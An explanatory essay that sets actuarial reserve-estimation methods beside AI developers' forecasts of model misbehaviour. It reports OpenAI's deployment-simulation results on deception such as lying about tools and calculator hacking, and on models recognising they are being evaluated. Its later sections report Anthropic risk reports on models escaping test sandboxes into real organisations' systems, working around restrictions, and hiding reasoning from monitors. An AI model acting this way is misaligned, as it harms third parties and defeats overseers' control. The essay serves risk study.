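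The same data can show whether the insurer's original forecast of 160 was accurate. Dividing the claims reported so far by the forecast gives an actual-to-expected ratio of 0.69 at 12 months and 1.19 at 24 months, so the forecast first looks far too high and then too low. Dividing the chain-ladder ultimate by the forecast is better, and gives 1.13 at 12 months and 1.31 at 24. Both of these ratios correctly suggest that the forecast was too low, although the early one is less certain. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson ultimate is less suitable for this test because it already contains the forecast.

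### The public record of past estimates

Outsiders can check American insurers' reserves through Schedule P, a section of the annual statement that property and liability insurers file with regulators. It covers ten years of premiums, payments and unpaid claims for each type of insurance. It also shows how the insurer's estimate for each accident year has changed since it was first made. Actuaries call an increase in the estimate adverse development and a decrease favourable development.

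Such a history can be striking. Raiguel (2026), in *2026 Market Update*, a presentation for the reinsurer Gen Re, gives successive estimates for commercial vehicle insurance sold by fronting companies, which issue policies but pass most of the risk to other insurers. These are the estimated claims for 2019 accidents as a percentage of premiums:

| Age of estimate (years) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
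|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims as % of premiums | 65.4 | 71.5 | 83.9 | 94.4 | 101.3 | 100.7 | 100.5 |

Insurance that looked profitable after one year turned out to have cost more in claims than it brought in. The estimates for every accident year from 2018 to 2024 started at 73% or less and have since risen to at least 89%, yet the first estimate for 2025 was only 73.5%. This is a small part of the market, but it shows that a visible record of underestimates doesn't guarantee better first estimates.

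The wider American casualty market has had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Casualty insurance here means cover for harm to other people, such as injuries caused by a company's products or vehicles. Milliman's *U.S. casualty insurance 2024 financial results* (2025), which analyses annual statement data, reports that insurers first estimated claims for accident years 2015 to 2019 at 65–70% of premiums. They later raised the estimates to 75–80%, which increased the expected cost of claims by roughly 15%.

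In 2024, insurers increased their casualty reserves for all earlier years by $15.8 billion, or 5.9%, the largest increase on record. About $4.1 billion of this was for 2015 to 2019, which added almost 10% to the reserves insurers still held for those years. Milliman attributes much of the increase to "social inflation", a term for rising jury awards, more litigation and changing attitudes to liability. The chain ladder could not have predicted this from older years when these pressures were weaker.

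As in experience studies, an overall figure can look accurate because errors cancel. In 2024, reserves turned out to be $6.4 billion too high for workplace injuries and $1.7 billion too high for other liability insurance. These surpluses partly offset shortfalls elsewhere, leaving combined adverse development of $7.8 billion, or 1.5% of reserves. Before 2023, the combined total had been favourable for 17 years in a row, even though the casualty estimates for 2015 to 2019 were already proving too low.

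Insurers' estimates for 2020 to 2022 rose again, from about 67% of premiums towards 70%, even though insurers had raised prices by the early 2020s. In earlier periods of high prices, their first estimates had usually been too high. S&P Global (2025) found that insurers added $4.71 billion to reserves for the three most recent accident years in 2024, compared with $603 million the year before. *Liability Insurers Face Unexpected Reserve Headwinds in Recent Years* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that one large category of general liability insurance had another $7.30 billion of adverse development in 2025, again concentrated in recent years.

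### When the past is a poor guide

Development factors are reliable only if claims arrive, and insurers handle them, as they did before. Suppose customers begin reporting faster, so that 70% of claims arrive within 12 months instead of 60.6%. A first count of 110 would then imply an ultimate count of 157, but the old factors would still give 181.5.

Changes in how staff value claims cause similar errors. Actuaries can apply the chain ladder to payments alone or to reported costs, which also include the staff's estimates for open claims. If staff start setting higher estimates, reported costs rise even when the true cost of claims hasn't changed. Friedland tests several methods on invented car insurance data for which the correct IBNR is known. The figures are in thousands of dollars:

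| What changed | Correct IBNR | Chain ladder, reported costs | Chain ladder, payments | Bornhuetter-Ferguson, reported costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims became costlier relative to premiums | 602 | 602 | 602 | 439 |
| Staff set higher estimates for open claims | 253 | 501 | 253 | 458 |
| Both of these | 348 | 694 | 348 | 460 |
| Commercial vehicles became a larger share | 2,391 | 2,153 | 1,723 | 2,168 |

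When staff set higher estimates, the chain ladder based on reported costs gives almost twice the correct IBNR. Basing it on payments avoids that error, but gives the worst result in the table when the mix of vehicles changes, and would also fail if the insurer changed how quickly it settled claims. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method does badly when claims become costlier because Friedland leaves the prior unchanged. She points out that this comparison is unfair, since an actuary would often notice the trend and adjust the prior.

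Because no method works best in every situation, actuaries usually run several and investigate when the results differ. Two estimates of IBNR (incurred but not reported), one based on payments and one based on reported costs, differed by about 10% for American private car insurance as a whole, but by 138% for one insurer that had changed how it valued and settled claims.

The Actuarial Standards Board requires actuaries to consider using more than one method and to explain why if they use only one. They must also consider whether conditions have changed in ways the data do not yet reflect. When they update an estimate, they should disclose important changes in their methods and assumptions and give the reasons, but they do not have to calculate how much each change affected the result. A reader may therefore be unable to tell how much of a revision came from new claims and how much from a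 new method. The Actuarial Standards Board (2026) has since approved a proposal to revise the standard.

New kinds of claim are even harder to estimate, because no earlier year shows how they develop. Asbestos is the classic case, since people became ill decades after breathing in the fibres. According to an appendix to the standard, future mass claims of as yet unidentified kinds, such as "the next asbestos", are generally considered impossible to estimate reliably. Actuaries may leave them out of a central estimate, so even a careful reserve may include nothing for them.

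### Why insurers may misstate reserves

Raising a reserve lowers the profit an insurer reports that year, and lowering one increases it. Managers can use this to make profits look steadier than they are, a practice called reserve smoothing. Suppose an insurer really earns $30 million in one year and loses $10 million in the next. If it sets its reserve $20 million too high in the good year and releases the excess in the bad one, it reports a profit of $10 million in both.

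Insurers can also have incentives to set reserves too low or too high. Friedland notes that a struggling insurer can hide its condition by setting reserves too low, and that regulators may then step in too late to help. High reserves can reduce or delay taxes because they lower reported profit. Bornhuetter and Ferguson advise actuaries to choose a high prior if they are unsure, but "not so conservative as to run afoul of the Internal Revenue Service".

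Professional standards only partly limit these practices. Under the American standard, actuaries should avoid assumptions with a known significant bias, but this applies only to their own estimates, not to managers' decisions about what reserve to put in the accounts. After several insurers with inadequate reserves failed in the 1970s, regulators began asking for a separate professional opinion on the published reserves, and since 1990 most American property and liability insurers have had to obtain one from a qualified actuary.

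Schedule P can show a pattern of bias, but not the reason for it. In the smoothing example, it would show $20 million of favourable development in the second year, but it would show the same if the insurer had been honestly cautious. The casualty figures are also ambiguous. Milliman finds that insurers have tended to set reserves too low when competition kept prices down, but managers may have wanted to avoid reporting losses or may simply have believed their prices were adequate. Repeated errors in the same direction are also weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because a single cause, such as rising jury awards, can push up the estimates for many accident years at once.

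## Do forecasts of model misbehaviour match what happens after release?

The most detailed comparison for AI so far is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used deployment simulation to forecast how often ChatGPT models would misbehave, then measured how often they did. The forecasts were usually right about which kinds of misbehaviour would become much more or less common. But for the one release with registered forecasts, they did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

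### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. **Sample past conversations.** The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages to the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. **Regenerate the reply.** The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as possible. The researchers simulate only one reply, because simulating more did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.
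3. **Look for new faults.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze the forecasts.** The researchers add any new faults to their list and fix the instructions for an automated grader. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Measure again after release.** The same grader, with the same instructions, checks real conversations with the new model.

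Each forecast therefore has a defined event and exposure, and a fixed way of measuring. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also fixed the period in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI prohibits, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing web search results. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the study forecast 20 rates for each of the three later releases, or 60 in all. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

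They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of tests built from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests cover only nine of the categories. The other assumed the rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

### Predicting the direction of change

Across the three releases, the simulation and the challenging prompts both covered 13 cases in which the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not predict any change.

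When the change was smaller, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts in 9, which is little better than chance. This is a problem because a developer does not know before release which rates will change a lot. Nine of the 13 large changes also came from the retrospective forecasts.

### Actual-to-expected ratios

Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all 60 pairs. However, even a crude forecast will correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

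The actual-to-expected ratio (A/E) is more informative. For example, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce prohibited sexual content in 37.8 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 88.7, an A/E of 2.3. The simulation also predicted that the rate would be lower than the previous model's, but it was higher.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies:

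| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Actual | A/E | A/E if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Helping with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.18 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.55 | 2.18 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.74 | 1.13 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
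| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.03 | 2.55 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.20 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, even though that rate had more than tripled. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would become much rarer than in GPT-5.2, but it became about three times as common.

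The overall A/E across all 20 categories is 1.18, which hides these errors just as a life insurer's total can. The forecasts also tended to be too low. Of the eleven kinds of prohibited content, eight were more common than forecast and only two were less common. If this happened release after release, the developer could correct for it by raising the forecasts.

### The test against "no change"

To compare the methods formally, the researchers used the binomial negative log-likelihood. This is the logarithmic score added up over all replies. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the penalty is:

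−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

A lower penalty is better. The actual rate of calculator hacking was 35.2 per 100,000 replies. The simulation's forecast of 1.7 gives a penalty of about 388 per 100,000 replies, while a forecast of 11.0, which assumes no change, gives about 332. A perfect forecast would still have had a penalty of 315, because even someone who knows the true rate can't tell which replies will be bad.

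The researchers calculated the difference between the two methods' penalties for each of the 20 categories. The simulation did better by 97 points per 100,000 replies on lying about tools, but worse by 100 on fabricated facts and by 57 on calculator hacking. Over all 20 categories, it was worse by 65 points.

They then tested whether chance could explain this. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the researchers recalculated the result for every combination of plus and minus signs on those differences, about a million in total. In 66% of the combinations, the simulation did at least as well as it had in the real data (p = 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation forecasts better than assuming no change.

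This result depends heavily on a few common behaviours. If the fabricated facts category were excluded, the simulation would have been ahead by 35 points. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this difference partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the true rate hardly changes.

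An actuary would probably combine the two forecasts, as in credibility theory. A simple average of the simulated rate and the previous model's rate would have beaten assuming no change by about 47 points, and the simulation alone by about 112. This calculation uses hindsight and covers only one release, and most of the gain comes from forecasts of lying about tools, but developers could easily test such an average on their next release.

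### How the forecasts changed after registration

The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and the rules for scoring them. Registration prevents people from choosing a favourable test after seeing the results. But the final analysis differs from the original plan in two ways.

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the next day, so the second set of forecasts was blind to the outcome, but the researchers did not make all of it before release. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the forecasts only as "pre-registered".

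After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Correcting this single number turned a lead of 156 points for the simulation into a deficit of 65. They had also made an error in converting the challenging-prompt scores into rates, and correcting it improved those forecasts. Williams and colleagues report how the simulation did at each stage:

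| Version | Wins against no change | p | Wins against challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind to the results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The last p-value is just below 0.05, a common threshold for statistical significance, but the researchers say it does not confirm their hypothesis, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts they made entirely before release did not clearly beat either alternative. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, especially as both corrections weakened their case.

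### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers ran a third simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users instead of messages from GPT-5.2 users.

Suppose the original forecast was 10 per 100,000, the new simulation gives 12, and the actual rate is 30. The first two figures differ only in the conversations, so changes in use account for a factor of 1.2. The last two are based on the same kind of conversations, so the remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the environment. Multiplying the two factors gives the total error, a factor of 3. The two errors can also partly cancel if they run in opposite directions.

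For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since fixed this. This is encouraging because it is easier to improve a simulation than to predict how users will behave. But the fix still needs testing on a later release to see whether it removes the large errors.

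Changes in use may also matter more in future. The four models were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn that the results do not show how well the method would work for a model that can do something quite new. In a typical category, rates also varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's updates, such as changes to the models' standing instructions. The best forecast for the second and third weeks after release could therefore be wrong by the third month.

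### Faults that nobody had listed

A forecast can only cover behaviour that someone has thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The usual pre-release tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

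The trial involved real users in real conversations, but this did not help because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the replies rather than whether the replies were good for them.

The audit in deployment simulation is meant to fill this gap. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released without knowing about the behaviour. The researchers later found it by running the audit on a simulation of that release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. The study did not include GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether the audit would have caught that model's sycophancy.

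For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and the audit of real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample of 700,000 conversations. The researchers assume the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times, a strong assumption for faults nobody has seen before.

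### Do models recognise the simulation?

Models that recognise a test may behave better than usual, so a forecast is more convincing if the simulation looks like ordinary use. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to classify each one as a test or real use. It reports that the model labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

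The tests were often recognisable from their format, for example if they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

The researchers also looked for signs in the model's written reasoning that it was aware of being evaluated. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2–26.8% of cases in alignment tests, depending on the type of test, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all the measures.

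This advantage may be shrinking for coding agents. In the simulation of employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI notes that the original traffic came from several models, which makes the comparison less clear. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either Astra or Sol showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than Sol, so awareness does not seem to explain the difference between them.

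### Simulating coding agents

An agent can make hundreds of changes to files and systems in a single task. Letting an unreleased model repeat these actions on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools.

The researchers tested how realistic the simulation was on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and was asked to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model more information, including the original task record, a copy of the code from that time and examples of past tool responses. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

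For GPT-6 Astra, the equivalent figure was 42.6%, so the judge could tell the difference slightly more often. Simulations that look realistic may still give inaccurate rates of misbehaviour. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the rates were similar to the real ones, but the model was already in use. The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5's coding work but doesn't compare them with what happened later.

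### Can outsiders make forecasts?

Independent researchers cannot see private ChatGPT conversations, so the study also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to older models. The new models replaced the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations with their own.

On average, the resulting forecasts differed from the actual rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance but not accurate enough to choose between models with similar rates.

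Forecasts were much less accurate for behaviour that involves tools or longer tasks. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five models and found that errors in six such categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% of those in their sample consist only of a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing whether the model had doubts, became about three times worse.

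Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also appeared in a separate comparison using Anthropic's testing tool, Petri, the two rankings were almost identical. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the exercise with o3 as the judge produced nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does not rule out a shared preference for OpenAI's models.

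### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts since the study. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much prohibited content as GPT-5.5 on average. It forecasts a 40% increase in sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in unsafe replies about mental health. It also reports that the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

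However, the card does not check the company's forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it had changed its simulation so much that the old forecasts could no longer be compared with the new measurements. It promises to prioritise such checks for future cards.

Comparing the published figures directly could be misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 56 of every 100,000 replies might violate the company's harassment policy. The next card's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, about 85% lower, but that card found no significant difference between the two models in this category. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from the change in measurement. OpenAI could run the old grader alongside the new one for one release, much as insurers who switch mortality tables can recalculate their old results with the new table.

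For coding agents, the simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI says that monitoring of employees' real use showed increases "of similar magnitude". This informal check supports the forecast, but the reported result is too vague to calculate an A/E.

The GPT-6 Astra card, from September, forecasts misbehaviour only for coding tasks inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for two months by then, but the card's sections on prohibited content and alignment do not compare the forecasts for that model with its actual rates.

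### What the forecasts leave out

Even with a perfect A/E, we would know little about how much harm a model causes. The grader flags replies, such as unsafe advice about self-harm, but nobody checks what the user did next. One flagged reply might contribute to a death while a thousand others have no effect. The forecasts also describe what the model writes before filters and other safeguards act, so OpenAI expects fewer violations in the actual product.

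Using the same grader before and after release keeps the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all bad replies, a true rate of 20 per 100,000 will appear as 10 in both the forecast and the later count. The A/E will be 1, even though the true rate is twice both figures. Human reviewers could estimate the share of bad replies the grader misses by checking a random sample of replies, although they would need a very large sample for rare behaviour.

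The grader may miss some deception because it relies partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. If a model concealed more, the forecast and the count of detected deception after release could both be lower and still agree.

The ChatGPT results also cover only some of OpenAI's users. The study left out business accounts, the Codex coding agent and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. It also excluded conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People planning a crime may well use temporary chats or refuse to share their data, so the sample could understate deliberate misuse. The method also cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less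 than about once in 200,000 messages, and many of the most serious harms are rarer than that.

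## How have developers' judgements of severe risk held up against incidents?

The most severe harms are too rare to forecast from a sample of conversations, so developers usually rate them in words, such as "very low". Anthropic's ratings are the best ones to check because it publishes risk reports every few months and assesses many of the same risks each time. No catastrophe of the kind these reports describe has occurred. But in August 2026, Anthropic raised two of its ratings from "very low" to "low", one of them for a period that had already ended. It has also discovered serious incidents months after they happened.

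### What Anthropic claimed in February

The series began with a trial run in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk that the company's models would act against people's intentions in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar report on its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. That month Anthropic also issued its first company-wide risk report, and in April Anthropic assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. These were its ratings for misalignment:

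| Published | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Models up to mid-July, including Claude Mythos 5 | Low |

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report on Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic considered eight ways in which a model might prepare the ground for a catastrophe. They included doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding back doors in code and escaping the company's control. Anthropic gave four general reasons for thinking the risk was very low:

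- Its training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals of its own.
- Tests, studies of the model's internal workings and monitoring of early use had found no evidence of such goals.
- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those checks.
- It had limited ability to reason without revealing its thoughts in writing or to carry out complex long-term plans, so security and monitoring would make ambitious harm very difficult.

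These reasons depend on factual claims that later events can contradict, even though the reasons themselves don't come from counting events. One such claim is that the checks would reveal serious misbehaviour.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers models up to 15 July. It divides the risk from misalignment into known misbehaviour, unknown misbehaviour that would appear in many situations, and unknown misbehaviour that would appear only in particular contexts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that Anthropic breaks each part down in the same way:

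expected harm = probability of the misbehaviour × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards do not prevent

Incidents can change any of these factors. Suppose a developer believes its safeguards prevent 99% of the harm, then learns that they prevent only 90%. The last factor rises from 1% to 10%, so the estimated risk increases tenfold even though the model is the same.

Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

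The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that hacking is not one of the catastrophic threats that Anthropic rates. The incidents were therefore indirect evidence about how the models behave and how well people supervise them, not examples of the event being rated.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for omissions. The model's review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior staff on both sides. It also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", a criticism Anthropic accepted. The review was hardly independent, since Anthropic made the model, but it drew on records that outsiders cannot see.

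Mowshowitz argues that an overall risk rating of "very low" would have been misleading. In one of its supporting claims, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its sources. Anthropic could reply that it used this claim to justify analysing only accidental misalignment. The rating would then be consistent but cover less than many readers might assume.

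### The filters that were off for eleven months

The other revision concerned existing types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping people make these weapons. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models' replies. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened these people, often weakly. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of flagged messages, which made the gap harder to notice.

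Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. This check could identify false alarms, but not harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 had failed to flag.

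Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it raised its February rating from "very low" to "low" because the earlier report had not considered these platforms.

The February rating assumed a safeguard that was missing for part of the period it covered, so the risk estimate for that period should be higher, even though nothing is known to have gone wrong. Similarly, if an insurer charges a warehouse a low premium because it has sprinklers, but they were switched off all year, the premium was too low even if there was no fire.

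Anthropic also wrote that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In actuarial terms, this is an argument for a larger allowance for events that have been incurred but not reported (IBNR).

Anthropic's training errors support that concern. Developers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but this works less well if training rewards the model for reasoning that looks good. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning out of the process that scores the model's work. Mowshowitz quotes the company admitting that it repeatedly thought it had fixed almost all the cases where reasoning leaked into scoring, then found more. The latest estimates were that leaks affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5.

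### Incidents discovered late

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI's own report shows that one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, but nobody escalated them.

The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that staff began the search on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulated. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic tried to notify the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the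 intrusions.

The search covered 141,006 test runs but was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found another set in which models had internet access. That set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The number of known serious incidents in Anthropic's tests had changed as follows:

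| Date in 2026 | Known incidents | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 0 | |
| 24 July | 3 | Search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| August | 4 | Further transcripts gathered for METR |
| 9 September | 4 | Wider scan found no more |

The total for a past period grew as people learned more about it, which actuaries call development. Anthropic published its report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February, after the January incident but six months before the company discovered it.

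In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further, less serious cases involving actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. These cases add to the total if breaching a stated limit is enough to count as an incident, but not if an incident must be as serious as the earlier four.

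### The same incidents, judged more seriously

Development also includes changes in the value of known claims, and Anthropic's view of these incidents changed in a similar way. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The models had been told they had no internet access, and their written reasoning often described the real systems as part of a simulation. By September, the company thought it had trusted that reasoning too much.

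Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It considered the behaviour more serious than anything of this kind in its earlier system cards, a change that a count of incidents alone would not show.

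### Why actuarial development factors would not work

Anthropic knew of no incidents on 20 July. The chain-ladder method multiplies the number of known incidents by a factor, so it would have predicted none. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method would have needed a prior estimate, and there were no earlier years of comparable incidents to base one on.

These incidents also differ from most insurance claims, which are made because someone has been injured or lost money. Anthropic found the incidents by searching for them, and the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. It found three within two days of starting the search. If OpenAI had made its disclosure in October, Anthropic's record might have stayed clean for several more months without its models being any safer.

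The growth from three to four therefore doesn't give a development factor for other years or companies, especially if developers begin checking transcripts sooner.

The wider scan is reassuring about serious incidents in the records it covered, but it depended on automated searches. The first stage discarded about 98% of the transcripts. An incident would remain unknown if that stage missed signs of internet access or if Claude misjudged the transcript. Anthropic could estimate how many incidents the scan missed by having people read a random sample of rejected transcripts, although serious incidents are so rare that the sample might contain none. It could also check the scan by inserting test cases with known problems.

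### A rate depends on what counts as exposure

The first three incidents involved six runs, or about 4.3 per 100,000 of the runs in the initial search. The fourth incident added one more, and seven runs out of 481 million transcripts would be about 0.0015 per 100,000. The apparent rate falls by a factor of almost 3,000 because most of the extra transcripts came from other kinds of work. Neither figure measures how often a model will attack a real system when it is able to and its task encourages hacking.

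A test by the UK's AI Security Institute bears more directly on that question. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This was one exercise with the model's usual protections against hacking switched off, so the figure does not apply to hacking tests in general or to ordinary use.

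Anthropic later built its own simulation of the situation Mythos 5 had faced. In the most closely matched exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This suggests an improvement, but Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

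### Testing and public release

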